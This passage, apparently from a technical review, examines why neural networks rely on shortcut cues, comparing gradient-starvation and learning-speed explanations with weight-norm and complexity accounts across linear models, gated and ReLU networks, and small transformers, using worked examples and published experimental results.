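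In the linearised model, the regularised loss has exactly one minimum, and gradient descent with small enough steps reaches it from any starting point. The theorem compares responses at that minimum, so neither the order of learning nor the learning rate can affect them. Pezeshki and colleagues state that their theory requires the α's to reach the same solution as real training, but not to follow the same path.

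The two-cue model shows that starvation can occur regardless of which cue is learned first. If the loss is the average cross-entropy over the examples plus the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ = 0.01, cue 2 alone contributes 3.36 to the margin at the minimum. Its contribution falls to 1.96 beside a second cue of the same size, to 0.93 beside a cue twice as large and to 0.52 beside one three times as large. In the twice-as-large case, a model that trained on cue 2 first and on both cues later would still end at 0.93. The larger cue ends up with more of the margin because it adds more margin for the same weight. The complexity explanation predicts the same figures if complexity is measured by weight norm.

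The earlier theorem, from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018), is about the path of training, because its bound applies when training stops. Both theorems are called gradient starvation, but only the earlier one describes a network learning one cue more slowly because it has already learned more of another.

### The maximum-margin limit

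Without weight decay, the loss has no minimum at finite weights if some linear rule classifies the data perfectly. The weights of a linear model then keep growing in the smallest-norm direction described above, also called the maximum-margin solution. Soudry and colleagues note that Rosset and colleagues had already shown that the regularised minimum approaches this direction when λ shrinks to zero. The end point in *Gradient Starvation* is therefore closely related to the direction that unregularised training approaches.

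The limit does not depend on the starting weights, or on the step size if it is small enough. As the margins grow, each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−m), where m is its margin, so the examples with the smallest margins eventually supply almost all of the gradient. Their accumulated updates become much larger than the starting weights.

However, for almost all data sets the distance to the final direction shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. If a model needs 10,000 steps to come within a certain distance of that direction, it needs about 100 million to halve that distance. Soudry and colleagues also observed slow change in a deep image classifier. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the norm of its last layer grew from 20.3 to 27.5, while its error on held-out images fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%. An ordinary training run can therefore end far from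 the limit, with the effects of its early steps still visible.

These early effects don't appear in the two-cue model, because its weights point in the same direction throughout training as they do at the end. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof that each gradient of a linear model under cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the training inputs. In the two-cue model all the inputs are multiples of (2, 1), so weights that start at zero can only move along that direction, which is also the direction of the smallest-norm solution. Changing the cue sizes would not separate the two explanations, because a perfect cue's learning speed and its share of the margin in the smallest-norm solution are both proportional to the square of its size.

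Changing the step sizes can change which cue the model follows. Suppose the optimizer takes steps a tenth as large for w₁ as for w₂. Cue 1 then contributes 0.4 to the margin for every 1 from cue 2, and the model follows cue 2 on a conflict test however long it trains. With the smallest weights that fit the data, cue 1 would still contribute four times as much as cue 2. The theorem by Soudry and colleagues does not apply here because it assumes a single step size for all weights. But if the loss includes even a little weight decay, the model eventually reaches the four-to-one ratio, because changing the step sizes does not move the minimum of the loss.

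The maximum-margin limit has other restrictions:

- Some linear rule must classify the data perfectly. If the classes overlap so that no linear rule can, the loss of a linear model has a finite minimum even without weight decay. Doubling the size of a cue then merely halves its weight there. This fits the finding by Hermann and colleagues that linear models showed little bias towards more available cues when neither cue was perfect. They found a clear bias once the network had a non-linear hidden layer.
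- The loss must have a tail that shrinks exponentially, as cross-entropy does. Nacson and colleagues showed that losses with heavier tails, which shrink only as a power of the margin, do not lead to the maximum-margin solution.
- The optimizer matters. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, adding momentum to gradient descent left the final direction unchanged, but Adam led to a different one.
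- For deep networks the results are less complete. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) cites later analyses of networks with one hidden layer and of some deep networks. But a small norm in the weights of a deep network need not correspond to a simple rule about the input. Pezeshki and colleagues make a similar point about the two moons, where a network can have a wide margin in its hidden layer and a narrow one between the actual points.

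### Blaming the preference for large margins

Slow convergence to the limit would explain shortcut learning if the limit itself did not use the shortcut, as in the task with two binary cues described above, from *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. But the same paper describes a second cause of shortcut learning, which remains at the limit.

On images of digits and everyday objects, fitting more training examples requires larger weights. Let w_all be the smallest weights on the core inputs that fit all the data, and w_min the smallest that fit only the exceptions, where the shortcut points to the wrong label. If there are few exceptions, w_min is much smaller than w_all. The model can then save weight by using the shortcut for most examples and fitting the exceptions separately. For a shortcut of size 1, the paper proves that its weight in the maximum-margin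 solution is at least

1 − 2√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖).

If the ratio of the norms is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut in an example where it was correct then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, which changes the answer on any example whose margin was 1.

Puli and colleagues attribute the shortcut learning in their linear task with noise inputs, described above, to the same preference for large margins. Their proof constructs a solution that barely relies on the core cue. A small weight on the shortcut classifies most examples correctly. To correct the k exceptions, the model multiplies each exception's noise by its label, adds up the results, and uses a small multiple of the total as its weights on the noise inputs. Because each exception's own noise is part of this total, its margin rises by an amount proportional to the number of noise inputs, d. For the other examples,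 the noise overlaps with the total only by chance and the overlaps mostly cancel, so their margins shift by an amount proportional only to √(kd). With enough noise inputs, the model can therefore memorise the exceptions without misclassifying the rest, and it needs smaller weights than any solution that relies mainly on the core cue.

Under this account, unlike gradient starvation, longer training may not stop a model from relying on the shortcut. If a lack of gradient were the only problem, a model trained for long enough would come to rely on the better cue. In Puli and colleagues' task it does not, because the solution that training approaches uses the shortcut. The model can use the noise inputs in that task to memorise the exceptions to the shortcut. The task with two binary cues has no noise inputs, so the shortcut's share of the output eventually fades. Puli and colleagues also argue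 that a bias early in training cannot by itself explain why a network fails to learn the better cue later.

They add that the small-overlap assumption in *Gradient Starvation* fails in their task. The assumption requires different examples to have almost perpendicular lists φ, which in a linear model are the inputs. Two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value have a dot product of 101 on average, compared with about 399 for an example with itself. A shortcut inevitably creates such overlap, since it is useful only if it recurs in many examples. Yet the logit penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues derived from their theory also works in this task, so the theory as proved cannot fully explain why the penalty works.

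Puli and colleagues explain the penalty differently, as encouraging equal margins on all examples. A model that relies on the shortcut has larger margins where the shortcut is correct than where it is wrong. They prove that if all margins are equal and there are more examples than inputs, the model can use only the core cue. But requiring equal margins favours neither cue when the shortcut is also perfect, as in the two-cue model, because any combination of the two cues then meets the requirement.

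Puli and colleagues also tried weight decay in a version of the task with 800 inputs. A very small penalty raised accuracy to about 50% on test data where the shortcut was usually wrong, but larger penalties made it lower than with no penalty. They argue that a tight limit on the weights forces the model to use the larger cue. The drop seems to count against starvation, because weight decay keeps the margins small and so preserves the gradient for slower cues. But a strong penalty also holds a linear model close to the solution it reaches in its first few steps, when the faster cue is ahead. Puli and colleagues cite a result by Ji and colleagues that gradient descent tends to follow the same sequence of solutions as a gradually weakening penalty on the weight norm. In a linear model that starts from zero, a preference for small weights and a head start for the fast cue can therefore look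 much the same throughout training.

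## Races between cues in deeper networks and transformers

In the linear model, a cue twice as large as its rival contributes four times as much to the output. Trained networks often depend even more heavily on one cue. The networks of Shah and colleagues still ranked the two classes perfectly when every complex cue was randomised, but did no better than chance when only the simplest cue was randomised. Adding a second layer to the linear model can produce dominance close to this, because each weight's growth then depends on its current size.

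### How a second layer multiplies a lead

Keep the two cues x₁ = ±2 and x₂ = ±1, but make each weight the product of two equal factors, one in each layer. This is like giving each cue its own detector, with one factor as the detector's input weight and the other as its output weight. By the chain rule, the update to each factor is proportional to the other factor. The products w₁ and w₂ therefore grow as

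dw₁/dt = 4q · w₁

dw₂/dt = 2q · w₂.

Each weight grows at a rate proportional to its own size, and the constant of proportionality is twice as large for w₁ as for w₂. So whenever w₂ grows by a factor of g, w₁ grows by a factor of g². q does not affect this relation, because it scales both rates equally.

Suppose both weights start at 0.001. When w₁ reaches 2, it has grown 2,000-fold, while w₂ has grown only about 45-fold (√2,000), to 0.045. The cues then contribute 4 and 0.045 to the margin, a ratio of 89 to 1. With three equal factors per weight and the same starting value, the ratio would be about 629 to 1.

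Most of this lead arises before gradient starvation sets in. When cue 1 contributes 0.5, q is still 0.37, but the ratio is already 32 to 1. Starvation then preserves the lead. For cue 2 to contribute 2, w₂ would have to grow 2,000-fold and w₁ four-million-fold, which would bring the margin to about 8,000. This would take more than 10^3,000 units of time, compared with 4,407 in the linear model. When cue 2 is trained alone, it reaches the same contribution in 9.4 units.

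The lead also depends on how small the weights are at the start, since smaller weights have further to grow:

| Initial weights | Growth of w₁ on reaching 2 | w₂ at that point | Ratio of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20-fold | 0.45 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 2,000-fold | 0.045 | 89 to 1 |
| 0.00001 | 200,000-fold | 0.0045 | 894 to 1 |

Large initial weights remove the effect. Suppose both weights start at 100 and we measure the logit from its starting value. Then w₁ gains 2 by growing only 2%, and w₂ gains 1 by growing 1%. These gains add 4 and 1 to the margin, as in the linear model. The very wide networks in the theory of Pezeshki and colleagues behave the same way, because their weights barely change relative to their initial size.

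Compounding also makes the order of training matter more. In the linear model, training first on cue 2 delayed cue 1 by about 123,000 units of time. In the two-layer model, if w₁ is still 0.001 when cue 2 contributes 5, cue 1 catches up only at a margin of 25,000, which no real training run would reach. Adding weight decay, with a penalty of strength 0.01 on the squared factors, makes a model that has settled on cue 2 switch to cue 1 after roughly 400 units of time. The smallest factors that fit the data use cue 1 alone, so weight norm correctly predicts the outcome when there is weight decay. The speed explanation is correct when there is none.

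Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, prove a more general result for two-layer linear networks trained on squared error. Let s₁ and s₂ measure how strongly two directions in the input correlate with the targets, with s₁ the larger, and let ε be the size of the random initial weights. When the weights along the first direction have grown to about 1, those along the second are about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). For example, if s₂ is half of s₁ and ε is 0.0001, the weights along the second direction are about 0.01.

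However, the two directions in this theorem predict different parts of the output. Two perfect cues for a single label count as one direction, here (2, 1). A fully connected linear network that starts from small weights learns them together in a ratio of about 4 to 1, however many layers it has. For one cue to dominate almost completely, the network therefore needs separate weights for each cue as well as depth. A nonlinear network can have such separate weights if some of its neurons respond to colour and others to shape.

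### The neural race reduction

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analyse competition between whole pathways in gated deep linear networks, where gates switch units and connections on or off for each input. With the gates fixed, the network is linear, which keeps the learning equations tractable, but changing the gates between inputs lets it compute nonlinear functions such as XOR.

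The main task has M groups of inputs and M groups of outputs. On each example the network must apply a fixed transformation to one input group and send the result to one output group, which gives M² possible routes. The network could build a separate pathway for each route or one hidden pathway that all the routes share. Either solution fits the training data. Only the shared solution also works on routes left out of training, so testing those routes shows which solution the network learned.

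A weight receives gradient from every route that passes through it. In the equations for this task, if P routes share a hidden pathway, its hidden weights learn at a rate proportional to P, and its input and output weights learn at a rate proportional to √P. With ten groups on each side, complete sharing makes the hidden weights learn 100 times as fast as those of a separate pathway, and the input and output weights ten times as fast. The shared pathway therefore removes most of the error before the separate ones have grown.

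In simulations, networks reliably learned the shared solution once training covered about 40% of the routes. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with handwritten digits and small photographs, using up to 10,000 combinations of transformed inputs and outputs. Networks with large initial weights fitted the trained routes just as well but failed on the untrained ones.

One shared transformation also has a shorter description than 100 separate copies, so description length predicts the same winner. But description length doesn't explain why the winner changes with the size of the initial weights, because the candidate functions stay the same. A complexity explanation would need a measure that takes the initial weights into account, as parameter-space volume can. Saxe and colleagues' theory is also incomplete, because they set the gates by hand and don't explain how a network would learn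 them.

### ReLU networks follow the faster solution

In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to ordinary ReLU networks, in which a hidden neuron passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Each neuron therefore acts as a gate, so they look for a gated linear network that learns in the same way as a given ReLU network.

The first task that Jarvis and colleagues studied has four examples. The class is the XOR of the first two coordinates, which are each ±1, and the third coordinate is Δ for one class and −Δ for the other. A linear rule that checks the sign of the third coordinate therefore classifies every example correctly whenever Δ is above zero. They compared two gated networks. One has a pathway for each class and learns the linear rule, while the other has a pathway for each example and learns a nonlinear rule. A ReLU network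 with 128 hidden neurons closely followed whichever of the two learned faster.

Which network learns faster depends on whether Δ is above or below √(2/3), or about 0.82. Below this value, the ReLU network learned a nonlinear boundary, although a linear one would have been enough. This counts against the idea that networks learn the rule with the shortest description, since the linear rule is just as short at Δ = 0.5 as it is above the threshold.

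It doesn't count against weight norm, which predicts exactly the same switching point:

- **Speed.** A pathway's early growth rate is the length of the average of label times input, counting only the examples that switch it on. For a class pathway, the first two coordinates cancel and the rate is Δ/2. For a single-example pathway it is √(2 + Δ²)/4. The two are equal when Δ² = 2/3.
- **Weight norm.** To give every example a margin of 1, the linear solution needs two neurons, each with an input weight length times output weight of 1/Δ. The nonlinear solution needs four neurons, each with a product of 1/√(2 + Δ²). The totals, 2/Δ and 4/√(2 + Δ²), are also equal when Δ² = 2/3.

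In a second task, the network had to output the properties of objects. Some properties stayed the same in all three contexts, while others applied in only one. The trained network behaved as if each of its context-specific modules were active in two contexts, with the modules cancelling each other's errors, rather than using a separate module for each context. Jarvis and colleagues argue that this happens because neurons that serve several contexts reduce the loss faster. More contexts and more hidden layers strengthened the tendency.

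### How small initial weights produce simple solutions

Theories of training from small initial weights derive a preference for simple functions from how training proceeds, rather than assuming a ranking of functions in advance.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) studies a network with one hidden layer of slightly smoothed ReLU neurons, trained with cross-entropy loss and very small steps. While the outputs are still near zero, the neurons learn almost independently. Each neuron turns towards inputs on which its activity correlates with the label, and the neurons that reach the directions of strongest correlation grow fastest.

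Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that when these prominent neurons reach a small size r, every other neuron is at most about r^(1+κ) for some positive κ, which is negligible if r is small enough. Under mild conditions on the data, this pattern lasts until the prominent neurons reach ordinary size. A network with thousands of neurons then computes almost the same function as one with a single neuron for each favoured direction. The data determine these directions, and widening the network does not add any.

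Data whose four clusters form an XOR pattern has four such directions. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that a sufficiently wide network uses only these four if it starts from small enough weights and trains without limit. The proof assumes that a network with just four neurons converges in the expected way, and they support this assumption with simulations. In a separate experiment with 4,096 neurons, almost all of the neurons lined up with the four directions, and the few exceptions had smaller weights.

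They also trained an 18-layer image classifier on pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, where each digit always appeared with the same class of photograph. They then shuffled the pairings and fitted a linear classifier to the network's final features. This classifier identified the digit with about 99% accuracy but the photograph's class with at most about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone. The network had developed much weaker features for the photographs, as near-total dominance predicts. But the digit is probably both simpler and faster to learn, so this result probably can't separate the two explanations.

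Zhang and colleagues describe how, after the first neurons have grown, the loss in several types of network stays on a plateau, drops quickly and then reaches another plateau. On each plateau, the network computes a function that a smaller network of the same type could compute, and after each drop it uses one or a few more units. They measure simplicity by the number of units needed, which are neurons, image filters or attention heads, depending on the architecture. They analyse why training follows this sequence in two-layer networks, but they also observed it in many deeper ones. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) prove that, in the best direction for leaving the region near zero weights, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. In layer 16, it is therefore at least twice as large.

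Under these theories, a network adds units only while there is error left to reduce, so gradient starvation can leave it with the simple function it learned early on. This makes it hard to treat simplicity and speed as competing explanations, because a network that starts from small weights learns simple functions first.

Random initial weights can also determine which unit learns first. In simplified attention networks, each unit's growth rate rises roughly with the square of its size, so the unit with the largest initial weights grows long before the others. Zhang and colleagues found that making all directions in the data equally strong removed the later plateaus in linear networks but not in these attention networks.

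### Memorising an answer or looking it up

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, combine attention, which retrieves information from elsewhere in the input, with feed-forward layers, which process the result. They can do in-context learning, which means using examples in the input to solve a new problem without any change to their weights.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, trained a small transformer on a task it could solve in two ways. They generated K random items and gave each a random label of +1 or −1. Each input listed 100 items with their labels, then repeated one of them without its label, and the network had to predict the missing label. It could memorise the labels of all K items, or it could find the matching item in the list and copy its label. Either method works perfectly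 on the training data. They tested copying with items that were not in the training data, and memorisation with training items that were missing from the list.

The network memorised when there were far fewer than about 10,000 items and learned to copy when there were far more. Nguyen and Reddy argue that this happens because memorising more items takes longer, which gives the copying circuit time to form, and not because the network runs out of capacity to memorise.

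In their simplified model, the feed-forward layers memorise, the attention layer copies, and the logit is the sum of their outputs. Let β be how strongly attention focuses on the matching item, and w how strongly the retrieved label affects the logit. Early in training they change as

dw/dt = (q̄/N)(e^β − c · w)

dβ/dt = (q̄/N) · w · e^β,

where N is the length of the list, c is a number between 0 and 1, and q̄ is the average probability of the wrong label given by the memorising part alone. This is the same factor that causes gradient starvation in the linear model. As memorisation improves, q̄ shrinks and the copying circuit develops more slowly. The reverse effect is negligible until the copying circuit forms, which happens abruptly.

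For initial values near zero, the copying circuit forms if the total of 2q̄ over training exceeds about N√(2π) · e^(−β₀), where β₀ is the initial value of β. Nguyen and Reddy measured this total by training the feed-forward layers alone. The total was finite for every K they tried between 500 and 50,000, so these layers had enough capacity to memorise all the items. It grew roughly as K^0.7, so the theory predicts that the threshold between memorising and copying grows as N^1.43.

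They tested this and other predictions on the original transformer:

- The threshold grew as N^1.41, close to the prediction.
- The median time to learn copying was proportional to N, with a long tail of much slower runs.
- Near the threshold, about 250 runs that differed only in their random seeds split into two groups, which either learned to copy fairly early or never did.
- When every list contained exactly 50 labels of each kind, many more runs failed to learn copying. In ordinary lists, a chance majority of one label gives w a small push in the right direction, and balanced lists remove it.

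The first result supports the speed explanation because measuring one method on its own predicted the outcome of the competition. In the last result, the copying rule is just as simple as before, but the network often fails to find it. This shows that the course of training matters. However, the balanced lists also create a poor solution in which training can get stuck, so speed alone does not explain the effect.

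A network does not always keep the strategy it learns first. When Nguyen and Reddy applied stronger weight decay to attention than to the feed-forward layers, the network learned to copy, slowly memorised the items anyway and then lost the ability to copy.

### A race at one threshold and a capacity limit at another

In a follow-up, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence for both a race and a capacity limit in the same network. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes with ten states in which the next state depends only on the current one. The network could generalise by counting which states had followed the current one earlier in the sequence, or it could memorise the K chains and identify which one had produced the sequence.

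The first threshold was at about 94 chains. Below it the network went straight to memorising, and above it the counting circuit formed first. Gibson and colleagues tested whether this was a race by changing the speed of each side:

- They reduced the gradient for one component of the counting circuit, which attends to the previous state, without changing what the network computes from given weights. The threshold roughly doubled.
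- They sped up memorisation by telling a later part of the network which chain had produced the sequence. The threshold rose about tenfold.

The first intervention is strong evidence for the speed explanation because it changes which method the network learns for some values of K without changing the data or the complexity of either method. The second is weaker evidence because the extra information makes memorisation simpler as well as faster.

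Between the first threshold and a second threshold, the network first learned to count, then switched to memorising, which gives a lower training loss. The time before the switch grew rapidly with K, and extrapolation suggests it becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. Gibson and colleagues attribute this second threshold to limited capacity. In a reduced model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that retrieves the stored chains lowered the corresponding threshold tenfold.

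The two methods also overlap. In Gibson and colleagues' network, both counting and the more advanced form of memorising need the first layer to attend to the previous state. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a task in which the network eventually combines memorising with using the context. Cooperation between the strategies can help in-context learning to appear, even though another strategy later replaces it. A theory in which each circuit only removes gradient from the others would not account for this cooperation.

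### A rival account based on loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain similar results without describing any circuits. They treat training as a gradual accumulation of evidence about whether to memorise the training tasks or generalise. After T training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

γ · T^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β).

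ΔL is how much lower the loss is with memorising than with generalising. C_M and C_G are the complexities of the two strategies, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data needed to carry them out. They fit the constants α, β and γ (this β is unrelated to attention) to the behaviour of trained transformers.

Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As T increases, the lower loss from memorising can outweigh the complexity term, and the network begins to memorise. More training tasks make memorising more complex, which delays this change.

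The formula, with three constants fitted for each setting, closely matched the outputs of transformers on three kinds of task. On linear regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average. It also correctly predicted that the time before memorising takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula could fit with a weaker penalty on complexity.

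Gautam Reddy is an author of this paper as well as the two transformer studies above, and the accounts may describe the same process at different levels. If complex strategies take longer to learn, a penalty that only later evidence can overcome looks much like a slow start. Still, as they stand, the two accounts make different predictions:

| Situation | Race between circuits | Trade-off between loss and complexity |
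|---|---|---|
| Runs near the threshold that differ only in their random seeds | Some memorise and others generalise | All show the same mixture, which depends only on the data and training time |
| Slower updates to one circuit | The threshold moves | The threshold stays put unless the fitted constants change |
| Two strategies with equal loss | The faster one wins | The simpler one wins, however long training lasts |

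Nguyen and Reddy's split between runs supports the race account on the first prediction, and Gibson and colleagues' experiment with a reduced gradient supports it on the second. Wurgaft and colleagues could refit the constants in their formula after such an intervention, since they expect the constants to depend on learning dynamics, but the formula would not have predicted the change. The third prediction is the closest to the original problem of two perfect cues, but Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments do not test it, because memorising almost always gives a lower training loss than generalising.

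## Whether the slower cue stays unlearned

The last step of the speed explanation is that the slower cue is still missing when training ends. A conflict test cannot confirm this on its own, because a network that follows the shortcut cue may be in any of three states:

- It never built a representation of the core cue, so nothing in its hidden layers distinguishes, say, circles from squares.
- It represents the core cue, but its last layer gives that cue too little weight to change the answer.
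- It is still learning the core cue and would follow it after more training.

Researchers can test whether a network represents the core cue by fitting a new linear classifier to its final features, as Tsoy and Konstantinov did, using data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If this classifier is accurate, the core cue can be decoded from those features. To find out whether the network is just slow to learn the core cue, researchers have to keep training it.

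### What exceptions to the shortcut change

Whether the network eventually learns the slower cue depends heavily on whether the shortcut has exceptions. Shah and colleagues, and Tsoy and Konstantinov, used training images in which the two cues always agreed. Most natural shortcuts do have exceptions. A water background usually indicates a duck, for example, but a few ducks are photographed in car parks.

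Suppose the core cue is right on all 100 training examples and the shortcut is right on 90. If the network has so far learned only the shortcut, it gives every example a logit of the same size towards the label the shortcut indicates. The average loss is lowest when the network's confidence equals the shortcut's reliability of 90%, which corresponds to a logit of ln 9, or about 2.20. The logit stops growing at that point, whereas with a perfect shortcut it would keep growing indefinitely.

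At this point the probability of the wrong label, q, is 0.1 on each of the 90 ordinary examples and 0.9 on each of the 10 exceptions. Each exception therefore contributes nine times as much to the gradient as an ordinary example, but the two groups contribute equally in total, since 90 × 0.1 and 10 × 0.9 are both 9. For the shortcut's weight, these contributions have opposite signs and cancel. They have the same sign for the core cue's weight and add up to 18, compared with 50 at the start of training, when q was 0.5 on every example. The core cue thus keeps 36% of its original gradient, and half of that comes from the exceptions, although they are only a tenth of the data.

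*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) shows mathematically that if the shortcut agrees with the label on a share λ of the examples, learning the shortcut reduces the core cue's gradient to 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the correlation.

| Shortcut agrees with the label on | Logit at which the shortcut stops growing | Pull of one exception, relative to one ordinary example | Gradient left for the core cue |
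|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 times | 96% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 times | 64% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 9 times | 36% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99 times | 4% |
| 100% | None | No exceptions | Falls towards zero |

We can also calculate the delay in a linear model. We give the core cue size 1 and assume the model learns the shortcut so fast that the shortcut's logit is always at the best value for the core cue's current strength. If the model has already learned the shortcut, the core cue takes about 10 units of time to overtake it at 90% agreement and about 165 units at 99%. Without a shortcut in the data, the core cue would reach the same strengths in about 4.5 and 16 units. A reliable shortcut therefore causes a long delay, but the core cue still overtakes it, whereas the smaller of two perfect cues does not overtake the larger.

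This calculation assumes that only the core cue can correct the exceptions. A network can also memorise them, as the linear model of Puli and colleagues did using its noise inputs. The exceptions then no longer supply a gradient for the core cue either.

### Boolean cues with adjustable complexity

Qiu and colleagues tested these effects on artificial data in which they could vary the shortcut's complexity and its correlation with the label separately. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The core cue is a function of some of these values and always gives the label. The shortcut is a function of other values and agrees with the label on a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining values are noise.

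Qiu and colleagues used two kinds of function. A parity is the product of d values, so knowing fewer than d of them gives no information about it. A staircase is the sign of the sum of x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, up to the product of all d values. A network can learn a staircase one term at a time, because each term helps it to find the next. Both functions are harder to learn when d is larger. Qiu and colleagues define complexity by how long gradient-based training takes to learn a function, so their experiments cannot show whether speed or some other kind of complexity is responsible.

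Most of the experiments used a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, trained with cross-entropy on a constant supply of new examples so that it couldn't memorise exceptions. Simpler shortcuts delayed the core cue more, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core cue delayed it noticeably. Correlation had little effect until λ reached about 0.8, after which the delay grew steeply. The formula predicts a similar pattern, since the core cue still has 64% of its gradient at 0.8 but only 4% at 0.99.

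Even at 0.99, the network eventually learned the core cue perfectly. In this setting, starvation therefore only delays learning that cue, and a network that still follows the shortcut has not trained for long enough.

A network that would eventually learn the core cue with unlimited data may never learn it from a fixed data set. When Qiu and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples of the parity task, many runs ended with a low score on the core cue, and the result depended heavily on the random initial weights.

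#### Separate neurons and overlapping phases

Qiu and colleagues found that different neurons learned the two cues. Neurons that had picked up the shortcut early almost always kept it. Other neurons, which had put little weight on the shortcut at the start, learned the core cue. The researchers found a similar division in image classifiers by training a new last layer for each cue and comparing which neurons each layer used. On a task with photographs of birds, 135 neurons mattered for the core cue and 72 for the shortcut, with 6 in both groups.

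This division makes late learning easier, because the network can build a core detector without first removing the shortcut detector, but it also means the shortcut can remain after the recovery. At high correlations the shortcut was still decodable long after the network had learned the core cue, while at a λ of about 0.6 it faded. The loss is also lowest when the network keeps some of the shortcut. In the 90% example, the best logit for the shortcut falls from 2.20 as the core cue grows stronger, but only to about 1.1, the value it also settled at in the earlier linear model with two binary cues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) likewise reports that the shortcut raises or lowers the loss on individual examples throughout training, however strong their core features are.

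Parities roughly fit the simplest picture of the speed explanation, in which the network learns the shortcut first and the core cue afterwards. With staircases, the network learned early terms of the core cue while it was still learning later terms of the shortcut. A single learning speed for each cue then leaves out much of what happens, because the network may learn part of the slower cue faster than part of the quicker one.

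The overlap also causes a problem for several methods that correct shortcut learning by training a first network briefly and using its mistakes to find the exceptions. On a hard version of the staircase task, the examples selected this way matched the true exceptions poorly. The number of examples in both groups, divided by the number in either, stayed below 0.5 at every stopping point.

### When a saturated shortcut helps

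A shortcut saturates when the examples it classifies correctly have almost no loss left. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) argue that saturation can lead a network to learn the core cue, because most of the remaining gradient then comes from the examples the shortcut misclassifies.

They trained small transformers on sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied the share of training examples on which the shortcut was right and ran each setting with 30 random seeds. A run counted as generalising if, at any check during 15,000 passes through the data, the model correctly classified all 2,048 test sequences on which the shortcut was wrong.

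| Shortcut right on | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of examples | 33% of runs generalised | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

At 50% the shortcut carries no information about the label, so gradient starvation predicts the core cue will be easiest to learn there. The one-layer models fit this prediction, but the two-layer models contradict it.

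Chou and Hoang measured the cosine between the gradient from examples on which the shortcut was right and the gradient from the exceptions. A cosine of −1 means the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In one-layer models at 70% and 90%, the cosine stayed near −0.9 throughout training, and these models kept relying on the shortcut. At 90%, the gradient from the exceptions was about 9 times as large as the gradient from the other examples in the one-layer, one-head models and about 17 times as large in the two-layer, two-head models.

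The ratio of 9 in the worked example comes from a network that has fully learned the shortcut and stopped. Each exception pulls nine times as hard, but nine times as many ordinary examples pull the other way, so the pulls cancel out. For a shortcut that is right on 70% of examples, the same reasoning predicts a ratio of 2.33, and Chou and Hoang measured 2.37 in the one-layer, one-head models. In a trapped model, a large ratio therefore indicates that learning has stalled. The two-layer models might have a higher ratio because they learned the core cue, since Chou and Hoang measured it at the end of training.

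They explain the difference between the architectures by arguing that a one-layer model has to use the same weights for both rules, while a two-layer model can keep the shortcut in one layer and build the core rule in another. The two-layer models that generalised learned the shortcut first. Their accuracy on the exceptions fell to nearly zero, then began to recover after anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes through the data. Their attention also moved away from the largest number. In two-layer, two-head models trained at 90%, the largest number received 22% of the attention at the end of successful runs and 62% at the end of failed ones.

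The shortcut may also have helped because it is one component of the core rule. The parity of the sum depends on the parity of the largest number and the parity of the other four. A network that has learned the shortcut has therefore learned part of the full calculation, much as learning the first term of a staircase helps with the next. When the shortcut is right on exactly half of the examples, learning it first does not lower the loss. This would also explain why the shortcut helped even when it was usually wrong. In a version with three possible labels and the first number as the shortcut, chance agreement is about 33%. Two-layer, two-head models generalised in none of the runs at that level, in 93% at 15% agreement and in 90% at 50%. In the data of Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, the two cues used separate inputs, and the shortcut only slowed the learning of the core cue.

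The recovery was also fragile. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs at 90% generalised at some point, but 15 of those later went back to the shortcut. A second layer does not always help, either. In a three-label task with the largest number as the shortcut, the best one-layer setting reached 50%, while the best two-layer setting reached only 27%. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence for the mechanism as correlational because they did not intervene on the gradients directly.

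### Gradient noise and batch size

Whether the core cue catches up may also depend on randomness in training. Full-batch gradient descent computes each step from the whole data set, but in practice training usually uses a small random batch for each step, which adds noise to the gradient.

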